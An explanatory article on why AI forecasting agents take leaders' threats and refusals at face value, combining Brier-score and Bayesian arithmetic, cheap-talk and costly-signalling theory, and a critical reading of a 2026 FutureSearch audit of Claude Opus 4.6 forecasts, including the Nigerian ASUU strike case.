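# Why AI forecasters take leaders' stated positions literally and miss their incentives

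## Forecasting agents, and what an announcement is worth as evidence

A forecasting agent is a language model that searches for sources about a question, reads them, and gives a probability for the outcome. These agents sometimes mistake a leader's negotiating move, such as a threat, refusal or promise, for a settled decision. They also sometimes miss motives that nobody stated. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, documented both errors in a 2026 audit of forecasts by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

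The first error is literal reading, in which the agent treats a stated position as a decision already made, without asking why the speaker said it. Economists and scholars of international relations had studied how much to believe a speaker who has a stake in what the listener believes. They had worked out much of the answer decades before language models existed, and most of it needs only simple arithmetic.

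### From a question to a probability

Most forecasting agents are built on a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers add a scaffold, the software that controls how the model searches, splits up a question, repeats runs and combines answers. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander described asking FutureSearch's agent how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the agent had read 16 websites and started three subagents, further copies of a model that work on parts of the task. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Its rationale, the written reasoning that accompanies the final probability, listed conditions that all had to hold: vaccines against more than 200 viruses, approval and mass distribution by 2040, people willing to take them, and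 a way to measure the result. An agent from the rival company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%.

Other developers arrange the work differently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number. AIA Forecaster, a point of comparison in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026), uses a supervisor to merge the results of several searches and recalibrates the probability in a last step.

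Some of the simplest forecasting agents are the bots that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs to compare models. The bots share a prompt, which Metaculus has published. The model gets the question, the exact criteria for a Yes, and a summary of the news. Before answering, it must write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. Metaculus also reminds it that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly.

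That reminder discourages a literal reading of a threat, since a strike or an invasion would be a departure from the status quo. But it can encourage a literal reading of a refusal. If a president has ruled out talks, the status quo and the president's words both point to no talks. None of the four items requires the model to account for what the president gains by ruling them out, though a capable model may do so anyway.

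### Scoring a forecast

Researchers commonly grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. If an agent gives a strike a 90% chance and the strike never comes, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on that question. A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

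The Brier score belongs to the "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. A line of algebra makes this visible. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for misjudging the probability. This penalty grows with the square of the error, so one confident mistake, the kind that literal reading tends to produce, can bring a larger penalty than many small ones combined.

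Confident mistakes are common enough to appear in general tests. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight leading models on 287 questions in nine fields, from finance to geopolitics. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. A forecaster can only do worse than 50% by leaning toward the wrong answer. The figure counts mistakes made for any reason, and taking leaders' statements literally is only one possible reason.

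The cleanest way to test an agent is to ask it about events that are still undecided and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, by which time developers have replaced the model. So researchers often use pastcasting, also called backtesting, in which they ask the agent questions that have already been resolved but allow it only sources from before the outcome. Bench to the Future, for instance, pairs resolved questions with evidence collected in advance, and FutureSearch's BTF-3 is a later benchmark in that line.

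Pastcasting, or testing forecasters on questions whose outcomes are already known, is fast, but information about those outcomes can get into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. Sometimes a forecaster can infer the answer from the fact that the question is being graded. If "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" is graded in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search results can also reflect later events, even when restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the dates to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, an association that only the events of January 2021 created. A model may also know of events after its official training cutoff.

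They warn that news reports cover things that happen far more than things that unsurprisingly do not. If researchers write their questions from later news, they will find many threatened strikes that took place and few that quietly lapsed. On those questions, an agent that believed every threat would look like a good forecaster.

Fixed archives close some of the leaks, but as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, an agent confined to one cannot search the live web as it would in real use. If the agent misses a party's motive, that may be because the archive never contained the document revealing it.

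### How AI forecasters compare with expert humans

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. An earlier post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead, roughly a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. The institute reported likely parity in July. The top system, Cassi's, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41) and ranked above their median forecast on "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems had already drawn level in May on questions generated automatically from data series.

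The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. It adjusts for this statistically but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, pressed this point in *Not So Fast*. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published before the July result, reports that many forecasters think AI excels where numbers are plentiful but struggles with geopolitical judgment, where data are sparse and context matters; assessing a leader's threat requires this kind of judgment.

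On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Traders in a prediction market have presumably already discounted a threat they think is hollow. An agent that stays close to the price benefits from their discount, so its score is little evidence of whether it could have worked out the discount alone.

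Metaculus avoids this by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20.03 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

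There is less evidence on how the bots perform by type of question. In the spring 2026 tournament, they trailed the professionals by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.47 on numerical ones. Whether a leader will carry out a threat is usually a yes-or-no question. But Metaculus tells readers not to put much weight on these splits, because the samples are small. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. De Neufville was working with one of the competing companies.

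Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that open problems remain, including conditional forecasting (estimating how likely B is if A happens). About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these questions than at ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted still rated them below top superforecasters. A threat is a conditional statement, such as a union saying it will strike if the employer does not pay. To forecast the strike, an agent has to forecast how the employer will respond to the threat.

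### A strike threat, worked through

Suppose a union is in a wage dispute. Before it says anything, an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that it is willing to strike. The union then announces that it will strike unless wages go up. How much should the announcement change the observer's estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. It says how to revise a belief when evidence arrives, and it needs two numbers besides the starting belief (the "prior"): how often the evidence would appear if the belief were true, and how often it would appear if the belief were false. Suppose 95% of willing unions make the threat. Let u stand for the share of unwilling unions that make it too. Then

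chance the union is willing, given the threat = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × u).

The result depends mostly on u, the rate at which unions that would never strike threaten to do so, and little on the 95%. If bluffing is routine in this industry and u is 80%, the calculation is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.48), and the threat raises the probability of a strike from 40% to only 44%. If u is 20%, the probability rises to 76%. A literal reader takes the threat at face value without considering u, and so in effect assumes that unions hardly ever make such threats without meaning them. That amounts to a u of about 5%, which gives a probability of 93%.

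| Unwilling unions that threaten anyway (u) | Chance the union is willing, after the threat | Chance of a strike, if a willing union has an even chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 22% |
| 20% | 76% | 38% |
| 5% (the literal reader's assumption) | 93% | 46% |

The last column of the table depends on the difference between being willing to strike and striking. The union threatens to strike to get a better offer, so even a sincere union calls off the strike if the offer comes. If a union willing to strike has an even chance of reaching a deal first, a 76% chance that it is willing becomes a 38% chance of a strike. An observer who correctly judges that the union is sincere can therefore still be badly wrong about whether it will strike.

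Reading the threat literally makes the expected Brier score much worse. If the true chance is 38%, a forecaster who says 38% can expect a score of 0.24. One who takes the threat at face value, forgets about the deal and says 93% can expect 0.54, more than double the 0.25 from answering 50% without doing any research.

By the same arithmetic, silence can be better evidence than speech. If 80% of unwilling unions threaten, a threat raises the chance that a union is willing from 40% to only 44%. Silence, which is rare because nearly every union threatens, lowers it from 40% to 14%.

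The other consequence is that a low rate of follow-through (the share of threats that speakers carry out) in historical records does not show that the speakers were bluffing. The even chance of a deal was an assumption. In real disputes, a settlement is more likely when the employer finds the threat more credible. In the extreme case, employers give way to every threat they believe, and only the threats they doubt are put to the test. The share of threats carried out can therefore be well below the share that speakers meant. A forecaster still needs the follow-through rate, because the question is settled by whether the speaker carries out the threat.

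All of this leaves u unexplained. Why would a union that has no intention of striking threaten to strike, and what would stop it?

### When talk is cheap

Leaders sometimes make threats because they lose nothing by making them. Economists define cheap talk as a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that binds nobody. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a speaker who knows something sends a message to a listener who does not, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The two want somewhat different things, and both understand the situation. Crawford and Sobel asked how much information gets through.

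*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model in its simplest numerical form. The state of the world is a number ω, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the speaker sees it. The listener chooses an action a and receives −(a − ω)², so the listener wants the action to equal ω. The speaker receives −(a − ω − b)², so the speaker wants a somewhat higher action, ω + b, where b is the speaker's bias. In a wage dispute, ω might be how long the union could hold out, and b how much it would like the employer to overestimate that.

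Exact honesty is not stable here, because if the listener believed every number, the speaker would add b to the truth. A listener who expected this would subtract b, and the speaker would then have a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that only coarser messages are stable. The speaker in effect reveals which of several intervals contains the state, and the listener acts on the average of that interval.

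The case of two intervals is easy to solve. Let the border between "low" and "high" be t. On hearing "low" the listener chooses t/2, the middle of the lower interval. On hearing "high" the listener chooses (1 + t)/2. A speaker whose state is exactly t must be indifferent between these two actions, for otherwise speakers just to one side of the border would gain by sending the other message. Indifference means that the speaker's favourite action, t + b, lies halfway between them:

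t + b = (2t + 1)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.12, the border is at 0.26. The listener responds with 0.13 or 0.63, and the halfway point, 0.38, is the response a speaker at 0.26 would like best. A third interval is impossible at this bias because each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the lowest has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which is negative when N is 3 and b is 0.12. A speaker with this bias can therefore convey only whether the state lies above or below 0.26, however precise the words are.

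A smaller bias lets the speaker convey more information, with seven intervals at a bias of 0.01, four at 0.04 and three at 0.08. At 0.25 the border t falls to zero and the lower interval disappears, and from that point on messages convey no information. Speakers of every type send the same messages, so a sensible listener ignores them. Game theorists call this babbling. In the strike example, unwilling unions then threaten exactly as often as willing ones. With u at 95%, the observer's estimate stays at 40% after a threat.

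The gap between a speaker's interests and the listener's limits how much an agent can learn from the speaker's words. Neither the wording nor the number of newspapers that repeat it can raise that limit. Twenty articles reporting that a minister has ruled out a deal all repeat a single statement that the minister risked little by making.

Forecasters would still be wrong to ignore leaders altogether. The model has a single message and a single listener, while real unions and governments deal with the same people for years and can lose their reputations. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) reviews the human evidence, which is mixed. Repeated dealings can make talk informative again, and even in one-off experiments, speakers tend to reveal more than theory predicts. Some studies find that listeners trust a message too much even when they know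 the speaker's incentives, which is the human version of literal reading. Others find that listeners are too suspicious. Disbelieving every announcement would therefore do no better than believing them all, and u in a real dispute has to be estimated from evidence.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

If talk is weak evidence because speakers lose nothing by it, a speaker who wants to be believed has to send a costly signal, which is a statement or act that would hurt someone who did not mean it. In the strike example, such a signal lowers u.

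*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways in which leaders can make their stated intentions credible. They can sink costs, which means spending money or effort up front that they won't get back whatever happens, as when a government mobilises troops or a union spends its savings on preparing a strike. Or they can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they fail to do what they said, as when a union president promises the members to resign if there is no strike. Leaders usually tie their hands through what political scientists call audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down.

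In Fearon's model, bluffers never send either kind of signal. Leaders who send one go on to fight if the other side challenges them. They also do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tied hands bring a greater risk of war. Fearon found the absence of bluffing puzzling, because real leaders sometimes do bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offered part of an explanation. Mobilising troops costs money whatever the outcome, but it also improves the odds of winning a war, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible again, so even troops on a border are evidence with a u above zero.

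Tying one's hands is a form of commitment, an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling brought into the study of bargaining in 1960. His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Giving up an option can strengthen a bargaining position, as long as the opponent sees it in time. Commitment complicates forecasting because it makes a threat more believable, and the other side is then more likely to give in before the threatened act takes place. The danger is that both sides commit themselves. Fearon argued in 1994 that war can follow when both governments do so before either learns which is more determined.

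Researchers dispute how much this explains in practice. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any leaders who were constrained by fear of punishment at home for an empty threat. They argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech, and they found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also argue that concern for national honour exists with or without an explicit threat, and that authoritarian governments threatened by democracies do not interpret the threats in the way the theory requires.

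Above all, leaders avoid binding commitments. They prefer to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what will happen, when, or in response to what. Afterwards, they can usually back out by saying that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that a concession on some other issue has made action unnecessary, or that a boycott or a larger defence budget was the response they had meant all along.

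Defenders of audience costs reply that leaders who foresee the punishment will not make threats they might have to abandon, so the punishment will seldom appear in the record even if it is severe. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so for the simpler reason that empty threats are bad policy. The historical record cannot fully separate these explanations. Under either one, a forecasting agent should not assume that a leader who has spoken in public can no longer back down, at least until it has checked whether the wording left room to do so.

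Snyder and Borghard's evidence is also a reason not to be too cynical about threats. Citing earlier research on twentieth-century crises, they report that pure bluffs were extremely rare and that bluffers kept their language ambiguous. Leaders who issued an unmistakable ultimatum had almost always decided to fight. A failed bluff can be ruinous in a crisis that carries a risk of war, and a union or a finance minister risks far less by bluffing. Still, a threat that names the act and the date, with no way out, probably has a lower u than a warning of grave consequences.

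## The 2026 audit that documented the tendency

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and three colleagues at FutureSearch wanted to know why some AI forecasters do better than others, which leaderboards don't explain. They had human experts look for reasoning errors in the worst forecasts of the best agent they had tested. The errors the experts reported included taking leaders' stated positions literally and missing their incentives, and the audit is still the main evidence for both.

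### The questions and the agents

The audit used pastcasting. The researchers started with 1,499 yes-or-no questions that FutureSearch had asked in October 2025 and resolved that December. They dropped 82 for ambiguous wording, doubtful outcomes or unclear timing. The remaining 1,417 make up Bench to the Future 2, or BTF-2. About 23% concern regulation and policy, 13% the US government, 12% economics and markets, 11% security and diplomacy, and 10% court cases and investigations. FutureSearch, which has released the dataset, reports that 27.3% resolved Yes. Forecasting 27.3% on every question would therefore give a Brier score of 0.273 × 0.727, or about 0.198.

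For each question, the company saved roughly 10,100 web pages in advance. Agents search this frozen collection through RetroSearch, software that imitates Google. According to FutureSearch, RetroSearch sends each query to a live search engine, discards every page the company has not saved, and writes new snippets from the saved text. An agent can run months later and still see only the web of October 2025. But Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to have information that was not available in October, so it was ineligible for the test.

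All four agents ran on the same scaffold, a loop in which the model thinks and then searches or reads, up to ten times. A typical run took five or six minutes and cost between $0.14 (Grok) and $0.55 (Opus). In each run, the agent looked at 50 to 300 search snippets and read 5 to 20 pages in full. Liptay and colleagues prompted the model to research the question, write a brief rationale and give the most accurate probability it could. They included no advice on how to forecast because they wanted to approximate what a paying subscriber gets from an ordinary chatbot.

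| Agent | Brier score, own research | Brier score, research supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 (1,300 questions) | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 did best when the agents did their own research, by margins too large to be chance. The right-hand column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which Liptay and colleagues gave all four models the same research summaries and did not let them search. Gemini did best there, and Opus did much worse than before. Opus's lead apparently came more from the evidence it found than from how well it judged that evidence.

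This matters for the audit, which examined only Opus. An agent that mistakes a threat for a decision misjudges evidence it already has. Opus was not the best of the four models at judging evidence, so another model might make this mistake less often. Missing a motive can also be a failure of research, if the agent never looks for the event that creates the motive.

### How the audit chose its cases

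Liptay and colleagues gave the experts 130 of the 1,417 forecasts to read. These were the roughly 5% on which Opus had the worst Brier scores and the roughly 5% on which it fell furthest behind the reference forecaster, FutureSearch's own system, which combines several runs. That system scored 0.119 on the 1,367 questions that all the systems completed, against 0.130 for Opus.

The comparison with the reference forecaster guarded against hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that anyone could have seen it coming. A reviewer who knows that a strike never happened will easily find signs that it was never going to happen. But the reference forecaster could use only pages from before the outcome. If it gave 30% where Opus gave 72%, a forecaster could have reached 30% at the time.

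That precaution is sensible, but it covers only part of the sample. Five per cent of 1,417 is 71, so two groups of that size would hold 142 questions if they didn't overlap. The total was 130, so they shared only about a dozen. So on most of the questions where Opus scored worst outright, the reference forecaster's lead was too small to put the question in the other group, and the reference forecaster may have done badly too. On those questions, the experts had little besides their own discipline to protect them from hindsight. Liptay and colleagues do not report how many of the errors came from each group.

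Even among the questions where the reference forecaster did much better, the outcome helped decide which ones the experts saw. Two equally good forecasters who differ only by luck will each be far ahead on some questions, and anyone who looks only at the questions where one was ahead will think it had noticed something the other had missed. A fair check would also give the experts the questions on which Opus beat the reference forecaster by the widest margin, and see whether they found the reference forecaster too cynical about leaders. The paper contains no such review.

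*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that the frozen search may also leak a little information about later events, because the live search engine behind it can favour pages that those events made prominent. This would help any agent, so it cannot explain Opus's mistakes. But a system that combines several runs has more chances to find such a page, and the audit relies on that system to show what a forecaster could have foreseen.

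As a further precaution, Liptay and colleagues ran Opus again and kept only the cases in which both runs made the same error. This removes one-off slips but not bad luck. If the right forecast for an event is 20%, a good agent will forecast about 20% in both runs, and if the event happens, as it will one time in five, both forecasts will look badly wrong. In an earlier test, the researchers had run Opus eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts fell on the wrong side of 50%. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether Opus had reasoned badly on those questions, the collection lacked the crucial page, or something improbable had happened.

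### The errors the experts found

The experts thought most of the 130 forecasts were of high quality, although these were the ones that had performed worst. In 24 of them, the experts found a significant error of strategic reasoning, meaning one that an expert human forecaster would be unlikely to make. It is unclear whether the 24 includes errors that the researchers removed because they did not recur in the second run.

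Liptay and colleagues sort the errors into five types. Three are errors in forecasting technique that could occur on questions that don't involve leaders.

One of these is to consider the most extreme version of an outcome, explain why it is unlikely, and give a low probability to the milder versions too. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes a question on whether UN nuclear inspectors would inspect any site in Iran other than the Bushehr plant in the last quarter of 2025. Opus gave 7%. It had concentrated on the bombed enrichment sites, where Iran was refusing access. But inspectors had been quietly visiting undamaged sites since late August.

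Opus also relied on base rates after the process behind them had stopped. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by FutureSearch, gives an example. The Council of the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025, and Opus put the chance of another amendment by the end of the year at 95% in both runs. No amendment came. The earlier ones had been leading up to a deadline in October, and the large package adopted in September had left little to do. Opus had noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but still based its forecast on the pattern.

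The last of the three is to reason well and then give a more cautious number. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a simple case, in which Opus forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The primary had drawn 1.1 million voters, and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries, so Opus calculated a turnout of 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than two million people voted.

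The two remaining types of error concern leaders. In one, Opus wrongly predicted whether political or business leaders would follow through on a stated position, as with a threatened university strike in Nigeria. In the other, it failed to account for the main incentives leaders faced, as with a long-delayed environmental bill in Brazil.

In the abstract, Liptay and colleagues add a third strategic failure, "modeling institutional processes", but they don't define it or give an example in the body of the paper. An earlier draft listed only follow-through and incentives.

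The types overlap a good deal. FutureSearch's blog posts describe twelve cases, which may not all be among the 24, and several appear under more than one heading. The company presents three as literal readings: the Nigerian strike, a break in contact between the United States and Venezuela, and a collapsed initiative for talks between Israel and Lebanon. It also uses the Venezuelan case as an example of excessive caution and the Lebanese case as an example of fixing on the most extreme outcome. It does not count the Iranian inspections as a literal reading, but they could easily be one, since Opus cited Iran's declaration that its inspection agreement was void.

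After a leader refuses to do something, both the leader's words and the status quo favour a low probability, so the forecast alone doesn't reveal whether the agent believed the leader or was cautious about predicting change. Only the agent's rationale can reveal that, and it may list both reasons. A threat separates the two explanations better, but the Nigerian strike is the only threat among the three cases, and the only case that FutureSearch classifies as literal reading alone.

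### What 24 errors can support

The audit doesn't show how common literal reading is, because Liptay and colleagues give no count for any of the five types of failure. In *AI takes people at their word*, FutureSearch refers to "a number of cases" and calls the failure to recognise negotiating tactics one of the dominant strategic failures. But the paper describes only two strategic types, follow-through and incentives, so readers can infer little from "dominant" about how often either occurred, and nothing about how they compare with the three errors of craft.

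On the Nigerian question, Opus said 72% and the reference forecaster 30%. No strike came, so Opus's Brier score was 0.43 worse. As a rough estimate, if all 24 errors were that large, correcting them would improve Opus's average over the 1,417 questions by about 0.007, roughly two-thirds of the gap between it and the reference forecaster. If the errors were split evenly among the five types, about five would be literal readings, and correcting those would improve the average by about 0.0015. The researchers say BTF-2 can detect differences of about 0.004, so an agent could stop reading leaders literally with little visible change in its score.

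The true number could be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 1,287 forecasts. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they missed forecasts that were right for the wrong reason, and they expect a fuller analysis would find strategic errors among the accurate forecasts too.

The audit does not discuss the opposite possibility, that taking leaders at their word often worked. That possibility seems to me the more serious one for the audit's conclusion.

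Suppose an agent gives each of 100 announcements a 90% chance of follow-through, and the speakers carry out 90 of them. The agent's forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts for the ten announcements that lapsed score 0.81 each, which would very probably put them among the worst 5%, while the other 90 score 0.01 each and never reach a reviewer. The reviewers would therefore see only the ten cases in which the agent's trust was misplaced.

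Over the whole benchmark, Opus's probabilities were close to the frequencies with which things happened, with a typical gap of about seven percentage points. Opus could still have given too much weight to leaders' statements on the questions where those statements mattered. Testing this would require picking out every question on which a leader had taken a public position and comparing Opus's forecasts with the share of leaders who followed through. FutureSearch's released dataset contains the reference forecaster's probabilities but not Opus's, so an outsider would have to run the model again.

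The audit also gives only limited support to FutureSearch's claim that literal reading is a rare case in which humans are clearly better than AI, because no human forecast these questions for it. Instead, experts reviewed forecasts they knew had gone badly and judged that an expert would not have made the same mistakes. Liptay and colleagues do not say how many experts took part, whether they worked separately, or how often they agreed. It would be more convincing to give experts the October pages without the outcomes and see whether they put the Nigerian strike nearer to 30% or 72%.

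The audit also does not show that the problem extends beyond one model and one kind of question. FutureSearch says it could not rule out excessive caution in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the experts reviewed neither model's forecasts. FutureSearch has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on BTF-3, for which a paper is forthcoming. Liptay and colleagues warn that BTF-2 leans toward geopolitics, policy and economics, which may partly explain why errors about incentives looked so serious; a benchmark of weather questions would have produced no such errors. FutureSearch says it does not know whether the same gullibility affects everyday conversations with a chatbot.

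FutureSearch also has a commercial interest. It sells access to forecasts from the same agent that was the reference forecaster, so its own product helped to decide which of a rival's forecasts the experts would examine. Liptay and colleagues declare no competing interests. Staff at the company were more forthcoming two years earlier. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2024) opens with a notice that superhuman forecasting from simple software around a language model would make much of their work obsolete. The audit does include the full traces for the Nigerian and Brazilian questions, with every search and page read, so readers can check the company's account of those two cases.

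Liptay and colleagues also concede that some of the reference forecaster's accuracy may come from overfitting, that is, from tuning it to the peculiarities of these questions. If so, its better answers are weaker evidence of what a forecaster could have foreseen. FutureSearch answers in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that live tournaments are the real test, since nobody can tune a system to outcomes that haven't happened yet. At the time, its bot ranked first of 163 in Metaculus's summer tournament, and FutureSearch later listed it as second of 284. These rankings are good evidence that the company builds strong forecasters, but they don't show whether this one is any better at judging leaders' statements.

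### The search for independent confirmation

No other group seems to have repeated the audit. The closest thing to a confirmation is *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, some months before the audit. Karkar and Chopra tested whether news improves language models' forecasts. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets, filtered them to 392, and drew a sample of 150, with 25 in each of six fields. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered every question twice, once without sources and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created.

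News raised the four models' average accuracy on finance from 47% to 59% but lowered it on entertainment from 63% to 49%. Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and identified three ways news caused errors. One was "rumour overweighting", in which a model treats speculation about an action as if the action were settled. This is close to literal reading but not the same, because a rumour may be false, whereas the union leader in Nigeria did make the threat and Opus misjudged what it meant.

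Karkar and Chopra offer thin evidence for rumour overweighting. They give no count, and their one example is a question on whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. They write that the model first answered No, then switched to Yes after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely. In the log they print for this question, however, the model answers No both times, and its probability for Yes rises from 12% to 42%. Much of that rise may have been reasonable. The news included reports that tariffs already stood at 125% or even 145%, just short of the threshold, and the model had not mentioned those increases when it answered without news.

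Accuracy barely changed in the fields most like those in the audit. It went from 67% to 68% on politics and from 85% to 80% on geopolitics, and with 25 questions in a field, five points is little more than one question per model. Newer agents show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, whose eight models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, research improved forecasts in most fields but either helped little or made them worse on geopolitics. The researchers tentatively attribute this to coverage of unresolved disputes, which consists largely of commentary and competing predictions.

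When the researchers traced individual failures, they found an error almost opposite to literal reading. Several models gave an unofficial report, such as a launch date relayed on social media, more weight than a newer official statement. The researchers suggest that models give more weight to how specific a claim is than to who made it and when. A model that did this would follow the most definite claim, whether that was a union president's threat or a rumour that contradicts the company concerned, and would give leaders' statements no special weight. This would fit both the audit and the tariff example, though nobody has tested it.

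*WorldReasoner*, a University of Cambridge study (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), is relevant to another of the audit's observations, that Opus often had the right evidence and failed to use it. The study compared agents' sources and reasoning with a reconstruction of events made after the outcome. Access to dated news raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%, but accuracy fell to 64.4% when the agents also had to draw a graph of which events would cause which. The agents could find relevant sources and identify some of the important events but still fail to derive a good probability from them. The study measured how agents used evidence in general and did not examine leaders' statements separately.

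## The Nigerian university strike that was threatened and did not happen

FutureSearch's main example of literal reading concerns the Academic Staff Union of Universities (ASUU), which represents lecturers at Nigeria's public universities. In 2025 the union and the federal government were still arguing over a replacement for an agreement they had signed in 2009. On 28 September the union gave the government 14 days to act. It warned that it "may have no option but to" hold a two-week warning strike and then an indefinite one, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: ASUU Gives Federal Govt 14-Day Ultimatum Over Unresolved Demands* (2025). The lecturers stopped work on 13 October, after the deadline passed.

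The forecasting question was whether ASUU's national leadership would declare a nationwide strike that began between 15 October and 31 December 2025 and lasted at least seven consecutive days. The warning strike had started two days too early to count, so a Yes required a new strike. Opus 4.6 gave 72% in one run and 75% in another, and the reference forecaster gave 30%. No new strike happened, so Opus's Brier scores were 0.72² = 0.518 and 0.75² = 0.563, and the reference forecaster's was 0.30² = 0.09.

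One outcome cannot show which forecast was better, because a forecast of 72% scores better on average than one of 30% whenever the true chance is above 51%, the midpoint between them. The case against Opus therefore depends on its reasoning, which Liptay and colleagues published in full for the 72% run.

### What the agent read and what it wrote

The agent made ten searches and opened seven pages. Early on it read that ASUU and the government were talking and had made progress on several demands, including promotion arrears and unpaid allowances. It then read that the strike had reached its seventh day and wrongly concluded that the question had already resolved Yes. Two turns later it noticed that the strike had begun too early to count, and it considered whether ASUU would declare another.

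Seven of the ten queries contained the word "indefinite", and none mentioned a suspension, a settlement or any earlier ASUU strike. Queries like these tend to return discussion of an indefinite strike, which is what the agent found.

One of them was Chris Piwuna, the union's president, who had announced the warning strike at a press conference on 12 October. He said then that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back", and that "we will meet after the expiration to decide when to begin" an indefinite strike. The agent noted that the union would meet again after the two weeks, that further action depended on the government failing to address the demands, and that there would be no going back *if* the union began the next phase.

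In the final rationale, the agent listed the planned escalation and the "no going back" line first among its reasons to expect a strike, but left out the condition attached to each. It did mention that the union's National Executive Council was meeting to review the strike, but cited the meeting as evidence of escalation because many branches had voted to carry on.

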